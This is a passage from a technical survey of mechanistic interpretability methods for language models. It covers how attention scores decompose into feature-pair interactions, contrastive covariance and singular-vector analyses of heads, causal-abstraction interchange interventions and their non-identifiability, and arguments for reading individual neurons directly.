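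At the last token, the second method found a curve whose shape depended on the number of people in the text. If that result holds up, "second person" has no fixed direction, and a vector estimated from texts with three people may be wrong for texts with six. Averages like those of Feng and Steinhardt would miss part of such a code. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) warns that its own average-based directions may also underestimate a mechanism that is non-linear or spread over several subspaces.

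The index scheme has better support, because results from several methods and model families point to the order of mention. However, the interventions determine only which cells are adjacent, not their numbers. An analyst could relabel places 1, 2 and 3 as 10, 20 and 35 and predict the same answers after each swap. The scheme is also incomplete, since a model with a reliable lexical key can find Ann's drink without using her number.

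Gur-Arieh and colleagues make the strongest claim about a mechanism in large language models, because their formula predicts how the answers change when three signals conflict. The formula describes what the last token's vector contributes but does not specify which directions carry each signal. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for these directions in the queries and keys of attention heads and finds separate subspaces for order and lexical identity.

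The signals may be hard to find among concepts that have names. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) searched for role-filler binding in a small part of the residual stream that contains concepts the model can verbalize. Interventions there did not change which item the model assigned to which role, although control interventions in the same place had the expected effects. In two of three models, interventions on the same directions slightly changed the model's statements about the roles. A direction can therefore influence statements about who did what even if the model does not use it to determine who did what.

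## Attention scores as relations between pairs of features

Marks such as binding IDs can affect a transformer's answer only if a later step compares them, and that step is attention. An attention score depends on two positions, while an MLP layer works on one position at a time, so attention scores are a natural place to look for relations.

### From one number to a sum over pairs

Let $x$ be the activation at the current position and $y$ the activation at an earlier one. A head computes the query $q = W_Q x$ and the key $k = W_K y$, and the score is, up to a constant factor,

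$$q^\top k = x^\top \Omega\, y, \qquad \Omega = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

The matrix $\Omega$ is the same for every text. Now suppose that a dictionary writes the two activations as sums of features, $x = \sum_i a_i d_i$ and $y = \sum_j b_j d_j$. Multiplying out gives

$$x^\top \Omega\, y = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = d_i^\top \Omega\, d_j.$$

Each term is the product of the strength of a feature at one position, the strength of a feature at the other, and a fixed weight for that pair of features. In a real model, biases and the dictionary's reconstruction errors add further terms.

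As an example, a head with two query features and two key features processes the text "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. Alice's home city is". At the last token, the query features are "question about Alice", with strength 2, and "city expected", with strength 1. The key features are "belongs with Alice" and "city". The weight is 1.5 between "question about Alice" and "belongs with Alice", 1 between "city expected" and "city", and 0 for the other two pairs.

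| Earlier token | "Belongs with Alice" | "City" | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lives" (first) | 1 | 0 | $2 \times 1 \times 1.5 = 3$ | 11% |
| "Paris" | 1 | 2 | $3 + 1 \times 2 \times 1 = 5$ | 84% |
| "London" | 0 | 2 | $2$ | 4% |

The last column shows the result of the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Only differences between scores affect the result. The city pair adds 2 to the scores of both "Paris" and "London", so it explains why the head attends more to "Paris" than to "lives", but not why it attends more to "Paris" than to "London".

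The weights contain no entry linking Alice to Paris. If the text had placed Alice in London, "belongs with Alice" would be active on "London" instead, and the same weights would direct attention there. The head can therefore use a relation that the text has just introduced, if earlier layers have marked the tokens. A relation that holds in every text, such as the one between bananas and yellow, can have its own weight.

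### Adding the pairs to attribution graphs

Attribution graphs that hold attention fixed leave out the feature-pair terms in the attention scores. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it did not show why the model attended to that token.

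Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supply the reason by listing the largest terms $a_i b_j w_{ij}$ for the heads that matter. To find those heads, they split every edge between two positions into one contribution per head,

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\, A_h(p_s, p_t),$$

where $a_s, a_t$ are the strengths of the source and target features, $v_s, v_t$ their directions, $V_h$ and $O_h$ the matrices with which head $h$ transforms what it moves, and $A_h$ its attention from the target's position to the source's. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with that distance. The researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. The price is that steps through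 MLP layers are no longer linear, so those attributions may hold only for the prompt at hand.

For "Aunt Sally", the heads seem to combine a general tendency to attend to names with a specific tendency to attend to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally", only where these heads compute their keys, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to do this in 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate. When they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

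After seeing "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two pairs of features contributed independently to the attention score. "Mary" at the current token matched "token after Mary", and "name of aunt or uncle" matched itself. The cross terms were small, like the zeros in the worked example, so no single pair of directions could summarise what the head compares.

In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature was active there. Removing this feature from B and adding it to another option changed the model's answer. It remains unclear how the model computes this feature, because error nodes hide its inputs.

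The clearest example of a relation comes from asking a model whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found little sign of this. Instead, "concordance" heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and "discordance" heads did so when they clashed. The pair of yellow and banana features raised the attention score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, while red and banana did the reverse. Replacing some "yellow" features with "red" ones on the query side changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so they may check for consistency in general, although this evidence covers only two kinds of question.

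These lists explain attention scores but not attention weights. A position may receive a large weight because another position's score includes a large negative term, and an analyst still has to find such terms by hand. In many models, the score also depends on the distance between the tokens because the model rotates the queries and keys, and no feature in the residual stream represents these rotations. The method can only report pairs of features that are in the dictionary.

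### Isolating one shared property

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a method that needs no dictionary. The analyst chooses a property and collects queries $q$, each with two keys. One key, $k_+$, shares the query's value of the property, and the other, $k_-$, doesn't. Everything else about the two keys is the same. She then computes

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\, k_+^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\, k_-^\top\big].$$

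In a two-dimensional case, let the query be $(s, t)$ and the keys $(s, u)$ and $(-s, u)$, where $s$, $t$ and $u$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Only the product of $s$ with itself has an average other than zero, so

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The property that the analyst varied leaves a single dimension, and the other property cancels. In general, she applies a *singular value decomposition*, writing the matrix as $\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, where the $u_k$ are orthogonal to each other, as are the $v_k$. She keeps just enough terms to cover 99 per cent of the matrix's squared size. The number of terms she keeps is her estimate of the property's dimension. Their $u_k$ span its subspace among the queries, and their $v_k$ span its subspace among the keys.

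The researchers first trained single attention heads on synthetic data with two hidden properties of known dimension. The method recovered both dimensions as long as their sum was less than the head's dimension of 8 or 16. Swapping two keys' components in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one position to the other. When the properties didn't fit, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong. When they did fit, heads trained on continuous properties treated each coordinate of a property separately, but the method still returned the whole property as one subspace because the contrast had varied the whole property.

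In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads attend to the items of a requested category in a list. The contrasts for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each gave one dimension. Swapping the contents of the combined five-dimensional subspace moved only part of the attention, for example from a fruit to an animal.

The researchers also looked for the positional and lexical binding signals, using texts that place nine objects in lettered boxes. To isolate order of mention, they always asked about the same object and varied its place in the list. To isolate lexical identity, they copied each text and replaced the object they asked about with another, both in its box and in the question. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. The order subspace also worked for objects that had not been used to find it. Swapping either part moved some of the attention and swapping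 both moved most of it, so the model uses separate subspaces for the two signals. Part of the score remained unexplained, and such contrasts can only test properties that researchers have already thought of.

### Directions taken from the weights

Analysts can also look for the pairs in $\Omega$ itself. Its singular value decomposition turns the score into

$$x^\top \Omega\, y = \sum_k (x^\top u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k^\top y),$$

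in which each $u_k$ interacts with only one $v_k$. Several groups had noticed that these singular vectors often seem to match meaningful features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when they should. They proved that if a head has to respond to a single pair of features, $x_1$ and $y_1$, training gives $\Omega$ just one pair of singular vectors, proportional to

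$$\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1.$$

The matrices $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how unevenly the features on each side fill the space. If the features fill all directions equally, the match is exact. Otherwise, the singular vectors tilt away from directions where features are concentrated. In a small model with unevenness close to the highest level estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was still above 0.75.

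With several pairs, the match depends on more than the theorem covers. Singular vectors are always at right angles, while features need not be. They are also ambiguous if two pairs matter equally, because for orthogonal directions of length one

$$u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top = \tilde u_1 \tilde v_1^\top + \tilde u_2 \tilde v_2^\top$$

whenever $\tilde u_1, \tilde u_2$ and $\tilde v_1, \tilde v_2$ come from rotating both sides by the same angle. In their example with 20 feature pairs, Franco and his co-authors gave every pair a different target strength, which avoids such ties.

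They tested a consequence of alignment in real models. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few singular vectors should account for how far that token's score exceeds the average score of the other positions. In the Pythia-160M heads involved in completing "Bob gave a drink to", one to four singular vectors were typically enough. Randomly rotating the singular vectors destroyed this sparsity, and some of the largest contributions came from singular vectors with small singular values, so a few dominant directions in $\Omega$ can't explain the sparsity. They didn't check any singular vector against a known feature.

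*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that uses singular vectors to trace signals between heads. A candidate signal is whatever one earlier component, such as a head or MLP layer, writes along one singular vector of a later head. The method removes the most influential signals until the later head's attention weight falls below a threshold. It recomputes the softmax each time, so it accounts for competition between positions. On the same name-completion task in Gemma 2 2B, its circuits averaged 215 edges, compared with 7,086 for the method's predecessor.

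One of these circuits uses a relation. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four GPT-2 heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the head that copies the name uses this signal. When the recipient comes first in the pair, the same head receives different signals, so a list of the heads involved would not show the change. Such descriptions are only suggestive. A signal counted as interpretable if a judge model accepted its description more often for the signal's strongest examples than for random ones. In GPT-2, 63 per cent of signals passed this modest test, compared with 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

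### Heads that do several things

All these methods treat one head as the unit that tests a relation. Results from Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues in *Progress on Attention* suggest that some units of attention are instead spread over several heads, much as superposition spreads concepts over neurons. They trained *multitoken transcoders*, which imitate a whole attention layer. Each transcoder feature has an encoder at the position it reads from, a decoder at the position it writes to, and its own weighted mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

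Multitoken transcoders take the attention patterns as given, so they describe what information moves between tokens but don't explain why it moves where it does. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain the patterns by reconstructing them from learned pairs of one query direction and one key direction. The fit was poor unless they used too many pairs, and about a thousand pairs, all for continuing repeated patterns, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Problems with training may explain these results, but the researchers suspect that some comparisons can't be split into a reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs.

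*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for studying what an attention head does across many texts. One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, known from work on line widths, also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. A head that picks the answer in multiple-choice questions, by contrast, seems to perform one general operation, of which multiple choice is one case. It matches "about to produce content of this kind" with "content marked as relevant". Many of the features for relevant content are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together.

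A third head follows a more unusual rule, attending from a country to a city outside it. In 185 sentences such as "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", one city was foreign, and the country token attended to that city more than to any of the others 98 per cent of the time. The rule fits these controlled sentences much better than ordinary text. For example, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a", so the relation was not visible from the words alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

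Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a large model where a single behaviour is spread over several heads that are each hard to interpret. This is compatible with the evidence from the transcoders, because that evidence is about averages.

### What a head leaves undetermined

A head's scores don't determine its queries and keys. Take any invertible matrix $\Lambda$, and replace every query $q$ with $\Lambda q$ and every key $k$ with $\Lambda^{-\top} k$. As the short proof in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows, the matrices cancel:

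$$(\Lambda q)^\top (\Lambda^{-\top} k) = q^\top \Lambda^\top \Lambda^{-\top} k = q^\top k.$$

For example, the keys $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles. If we double the first coordinate of every key and halve it in every query, all scores stay the same, but the keys become $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The angle between two keys therefore describes the stored weights rather than what the head computes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) draws the same conclusion for any measurement that uses only the query matrix or only the key matrix.

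The product $\Omega$ is much better determined. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) considers an attention layer without position encoding whose matrices have full rank and whose heads all have different products. It proves that any nearby weights that compute the same function have the same products. The query and key matrices can differ only by a change of basis like the one above, and query heads that use the same keys must share the same change of basis.

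Rotary position encoding, which most current models use, leaves less freedom in the choice of basis. It rotates pairs of coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position, and a change of basis must be compatible with all these rotations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* shows that, if each pair rotates at its own speed, only a rotation and a rescaling within each pair remain. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128. Angles between keys are still arbitrary, because each pair can be rescaled differently. The average squared change in score when one key replaces another, taken over the model's actual queries, is a measure that avoids this problem.

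This freedom affects some of the results above more than others. In the head that attends to foreign cities, the cosine similarity between a country's query vector and the keys of its own cities averages −0.47 after subtracting the means. A change of basis could alter that average, but not the sign of any single comparison, because the inner products stay the same. The contrastive covariance changes from $\Delta C$ to $\Lambda\, \Delta C\, \Lambda^{-1}$, so its exact rank doesn't depend on the basis. The number of dimensions that cover 99 per cent of its squared size can, as can the split of a score into order, identity and a remainder. The singular vectors of $\Omega$ stay the same because $\Omega$ itself doesn't change.

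Fixing $\Omega$ doesn't determine which features it relates. Two codes that describe the same activation equally well can divide the same attention score into different pairs of features, so one analyst may report a mismatch where another finds only matches. The edges of an attribution graph depend on the choice of code in the same way.

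## Finding variables by intervening on activations

With the methods so far, an analyst starts from a part, such as a feature or attention head, and investigates what it does. She can also start from a variable she thinks the network uses, such as Alice's city, and search the activations for a part that behaves like it. This search doesn't require a dictionary, and her hypothesis predicts exactly how the output should change when she changes that part.

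### Swapping one variable

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the analyst suspects that it computes $(a+b)+c$. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, $s = a+b$. Under *causal abstraction*, the network implements the algorithm if some part of the network corresponds to $s$, and setting that part changes the network's answer exactly as setting $s$ changes the algorithm's answer.

The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching with a prediction from an algorithm. The analyst runs the network on a base input, 1+2+3, and on a source input, 4+5+6. She copies the part for $a+b$ from the source run into the base run and lets the network finish. In the algorithm, $s$ is now 9 while $c$ is still 3, so the network should answer 12. For the network to implement the algorithm, the prediction has to hold for every base $x$ and source $x'$:

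$$N\big(x;\ p \leftarrow p(x')\big) = A\big(x;\ s \leftarrow s(x')\big)$$

Here $N$ is the network's answer, $A$ the algorithm's, and $p$ the part that corresponds to $s$. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of test pairs for which the equation holds.

A single correct answer is weak evidence. If the part held $b+c$, the source would supply 11, and $1+11$ is also 12. The table shows what the network would output under several hypotheses.

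| What the part holds | Source 4+5+6 | Source 4+6+9 |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| $b+c$ | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| $a+c$ | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| $a$ alone | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| the total | 15 | 19 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Each number in 4+5+6 is 3 more than its counterpart in 1+2+3, so replacing any two numbers in 1+2+3 with their counterparts adds 6 to the sum. The source 4+6+9 gives a different answer for each hypothesis in the table.

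### Learning where the variable is

The part doesn't have to be a set of neurons. Suppose that two neurons hold

$$n_1 = 0.8\,s - 0.6\,c, \qquad n_2 = 0.6\,s + 0.8\,c,$$

and that the network answers $0.2\,n_1 + 1.4\,n_2$, which equals $s + c$. The activation is $(0.6, 4.2)$ for 1+2+3 and $(3.6, 10.2)$ for 4+5+6. Copying the first neuron from source to base gives the answer 6.6, and copying the second gives 14.4. Copying only the component along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ gives the activation $(5.4, 7.8)$ and the answer 12.

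*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method in effect rotates the activation space, swaps the first few coordinates and rotates back:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top\big(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

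The rows of $R$ are orthonormal and span the subspace for the variable. Everything outside that subspace keeps its base value. Training adjusts only $R$, not the network's weights, to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The analyst then measures accuracy on held-out pairs. She has to choose the number of dimensions beforehand, although Boundless DAS, a variant presented in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that too.

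The training pairs have to be varied. For the single pair above, copying the component along $(-1, 3)$ also gives 12. Only pairs in which $s$ and $c$ change independently can rule this direction out.

Even when the right subspace passes, the coordinates inside it remain arbitrary. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study representations divided into blocks of coordinates, with one block per concept. They show that any invertible change within a block preserves every causal abstraction built on the blocks. Reordering the coordinates also preserves these abstractions, provided that the analyst updates the record of which block stands for which concept. Mixing coordinates from different blocks may not preserve them. For example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ belong to different blocks, and the new coordinates are $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$.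 Setting $x_1$ to 0 then means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$, so the value assigned to $y_1$ depends on the current state.

An analyst should therefore intervene on whole blocks, which suits subspaces that recur between training runs more consistently than individual features do. In a small synthetic test, Zaghw and colleagues designed edits in one autoencoder and transferred them to four others, having excluded six more that reconstructed poorly. The normalised error of the edited outputs was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The theorem takes the blocks and the algorithm as given, so it doesn't help find them.

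### Supervised subspaces and autoencoder features

If a model has separate variables, an analyst should be able to change one attribute without affecting the others. The RAVEL benchmark (Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests this with facts about entities, for example by changing the country that a model assigns to a city without changing the city's language. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, point out that such attributes make sense to people but may not be the ones a model computes with.

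They therefore used the name-completion task, because researchers already knew its circuit in GPT-2 small. In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the relevant attention heads work with three attributes: the recipient's name, the giver's name and which of the two comes first. The researchers built a *supervised dictionary* with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for Mary as recipient is the average activation over sentences with that recipient, minus the average over all sentences:

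$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{recipient} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[h]$$

The edit that changes the recipient from Mary to Alex subtracts $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and adds $u_{\text{Alex}}$. An edit counts as correct if the model then predicts the same next token as it does with activations from a real sentence that differs only in the recipient.

For the sparse autoencoders, Makelov and colleagues allowed each edit to remove one feature and add one. Autoencoders with the original L1 design did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK autoencoders were competitive with it, as were gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Accuracy alone could be misleading, because a dictionary with one feature for every combination of the three attributes would allow any edit by replacing its only active feature, without separating the attributes.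 The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

The test conditions favored the autoencoders. The successful ones had trained on sentences from the task itself, and the TopK version had three active features, matching the number of attributes. The edits also worked best when the researchers chose features by how close they brought the activation to its target, rather than by what they seemed to represent. L1 autoencoders trained on general web text did even worse than those trained on the task. So an unsupervised dictionary can separate a model's variables if its training data and sparsity suit them, but these results give little reason to expect a general-purpose dictionary to do the same.

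### One small network, thousands of explanations

An interchange test identifies a variable only if no other candidate could also pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the competing candidates in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

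The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR with everything else deleted, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, accepting any gate whose zeros and ones fell into separate ranges of the neuron's activation. On average, a circuit had 536 consistent interpretations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could act as the intermediate gates. XOR allows several algorithms, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". They found 159 assignments of neurons to gates with perfect interchange accuracy, including assignments for both candidates.

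Going from two to five neurons per layer raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on up to four gates in parallel reduced the counts, presumably because it left less spare capacity.

These results disprove the assumption that a perfect score guarantees a unique explanation. But they overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A network can hold two copies of a variable, so both explanations may be right. Disagreement about the algorithm itself is more serious, but XOR has only four inputs. Apart from added noise, that allows sixteen pairs of base and source, each with a one-bit answer, so the test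 has little power to separate rival explanations, just as 4+5+6 could not separate $a+b$ from $b+c$.

Nobody can list all the circuits of a large network. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but the hidden layers in that part again had only three neurons each. We therefore don't know how many competing circuits would remain in a large model with millions of possible inputs.

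### Maps that do the work themselves

In the XOR experiments, each variable had its own neurons, while DAS allows a variable to occupy a linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction is broader and allows any invertible map from activations to new coordinates in which the variables are separate. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without a limit on the map, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, so the test cannot show which algorithm a network uses.

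Three of the proof's five premises are easy to accept for language models: the possible inputs are countable, the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables, and different inputs always produce different activations. Sutter and colleagues showed that the last of these holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. A fourth premise is that, at every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it. This can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

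Together, these premises let the map act as a lookup table. The activation still determines the whole input, so different combinations of base and source remain distinguishable, and the map can send each one to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The fifth premise is that the network solves the task. The theorem therefore does not cover a network that gets the answers wrong, although the paper's abstract refers to any neural network.

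Sutter and colleagues extended the result to such networks in experiments on Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. They used the same kind of name-completion task, with a variable for which of the two names is repeated, and their flexible map was a neural network. The models can't do the task with random weights, but the flexible map still reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on sentences it had not seen. As the 410-million-parameter model was trained, simpler maps became sufficient.

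A map may be impossible to learn even if it exists. On a task of deciding whether pairs of vectors are equal, the researchers tested an algorithm that stores the first vector. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent even with the flexible map, which could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not the full set of more than a million.

### Linear subspaces that join unrelated directions

A linear map can't act as a lookup table, but it can still find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case that Makelov and others described in 2024. One direction in the activations varies with the variable but has no effect on the rest of the network. A second direction would change the output, but it is dormant: ordinary inputs never activate it. If the analyst swaps the component along a diagonal between the two, the difference in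 the first direction moves the activation along the dormant one, and the output changes through a pathway that the network normally doesn't use.

Wu and colleagues replied that genuine variables may also overlap with directions that later layers ignore. In the adding network, for example, swapping $a+b$ moved the activation by $(4.8, 3.6)$, and half of the squared length of that step lies along $(1.4, -0.2)$, a direction that does not affect the answer. Overlap with an ignored direction is therefore not enough to make a variable an illusion.

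Sutter and colleagues show that neither direction has to be ignored or dormant. In English, the verb agrees with the subject's number and not with its gender, so a competent model should have no variable that makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman. Now suppose that the first coordinate of an activation is $-1$ for "the man" and $1$ for "the woman", and that a positive second coordinate produces "are" instead of "is". Both subjects are singular, so let the second coordinate be $-0.5$ for both. Swapping the component along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ from "the woman" to "the man" gives

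$$(-1, -0.5) + (1, 1) = (0,\ 0.5),$$

and the model continues with "are". If the second coordinate had been $-1.5$, it would have risen only to $-0.5$, and no other angle would have raised it further. This is why a pure rotation finds such a *parasite feature* only under stricter conditions. A linear map that can also stretch the space can bridge larger gaps, as long as the activations for each gender lie close together.

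The researchers trained maps that rotate the space and then apply a free linear map to two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they used such a map to find the absurd variable linking gender to verb number, and it worked on held-out sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The sum $27+64 = 91$ involves a carry, while $18+11 = 29$ doesn't, so copying the carry variable from the second sum to the first should turn 91 into 81. Earlier researchers had proposed this variable but failed to locate it with rotations alone, whereas the new map succeeded on held-out sums.

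Several checks suggest that this success was spurious. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal of the two-dimensional plane, but moving activations along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. Removing the whole plane reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at 99.1 per cent on average. A similar map could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than ten. The removal test is the weakest check because other components may compensate for the loss. Llama probably does not use this plane to carry ones, but it may have a carry variable elsewhere.

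### Which replies rule out the counterexamples

Restricting the map to linear subspaces avoids the lookup tables. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to use one of two equivalent algorithms for "($p$ and $q$) or ($q$ and $r$)". One algorithm's intermediate values are the two bracketed terms, and the other's are $q$ and "$p$ or $r$". With linear maps, the algorithm they trained the network to use scored 100 per cent, and the other scored about 75 or 65 per cent, depending on the network. With flexible maps, both scored at or near 100 per cent.

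The restriction would miss a variable that a model stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations. The restriction also does not address the XOR results, where each variable already had its own neurons, or parasite features found with linear maps.

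Testing on new inputs can expose a false match without any restriction on the map, provided the inputs differ enough from the training examples. In the name-completion experiments, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the random network but remained perfect on the trained one, where a linear map still scored reasonably well. Testing on different inputs also exposed the limits of the binding subspace that Feng and colleagues had optimised on texts with only two people.

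New inputs of the same kind are less useful, and for XOR there are none left to try. Both algorithms for the logic network passed on unseen examples, and so did the parasite features. A parasite feature generalises as widely as the two directions it joins, and a direction for gender may apply to almost anyone a text mentions.

Researchers can also compare rival variables directly. Geiger and colleagues found subspaces that fitted perfectly for two relations, whether two items are equal and whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". The entailment subspace consisted of parts that represent the identities of the words, so "entailment" was a poor description of what the network stored there. They could not divide the equality subspace into representations of the two items. The equality result is some of the best evidence that a network can represent a relation as a separate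 variable, though it comes from a simple task.

Comparing rival algorithms helps only if they imply different results for at least one available intervention, and in the XOR network two algorithms passed every available test. The analyst also has to think of the right rival. To guard against parasite features, she can run the same search for a variable that the model has no reason to use, such as a gender variable that controls the verb. If the search finds that variable too, its success with the variable the model was thought to carry is weak evidence that the model uses it.

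She can also check where the original activations lie. When Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map on subject-verb agreement, the activations for sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions where an intervention produces a verb of the same number. For the carried one, the activations for sums with and without a carry all lay in a region where the answer didn't change, so the swap had to push them out of that region to change it.

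## Neurons, weights and verbal descriptions as alternative units

Dictionaries, probes and rotations all have to be trained or fitted, and each can come out differently on a second attempt. Neurons don't vary in this way, because they are already fixed once the network is trained. Researchers mostly abandoned neurons as units of analysis because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in the autumn of 2026 several groups argued that this was a mistake. Others have tried dividing up the weights instead of the activations, or training language models to describe an activation in sentences.

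### The case for reading neurons directly

In many current language models, a neuron computes one number from the vector $x$ that enters its MLP layer:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_g^\top x)\,(w_u^\top x)$$

The first factor acts as a gate, because SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero. The second factor can have either sign. The neuron adds $a\,w_d$ to the residual stream, so its contribution points along its output vector $w_d$ when $a$ is positive and in the opposite direction when $a$ is negative. These two cases are the neuron's *poles*.

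Reordering the neurons, flipping the signs of both $w_u$ and $w_d$, or doubling one and halving the other does not change the network's behaviour, but mixing several neurons together generally does. Neurons are therefore identifiable up to order, sign and scale, so two analysts studying the same network start with the same list of neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this list is also readable. It describes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

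Cammarata thinks superposition was a misdiagnosis. His main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer once seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. He kept the model's size and data the same but retrained it with architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. After that, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had one neuron for cars in general, while larger ones had several for particular kinds of car, and the smaller versions didn't combine unrelated things.

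He attributes most of the remaining untidiness in language models to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which the range of inputs a neuron detects broadens during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An analyst who saw the neuron only after training might think that its inputs had nothing in common.

The InceptionV1 result is strong evidence about that model, but it doesn't show that language models avoid superposition. Readable neurons can also coexist with information that is harder to find. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an earlier experiment in which a new activation function raised the share of neurons with a clear interpretation from 35 to 60 per cent, possibly by making other features harder to see. Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on how weak an activation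 can be and still count, and on what is treated as one job.

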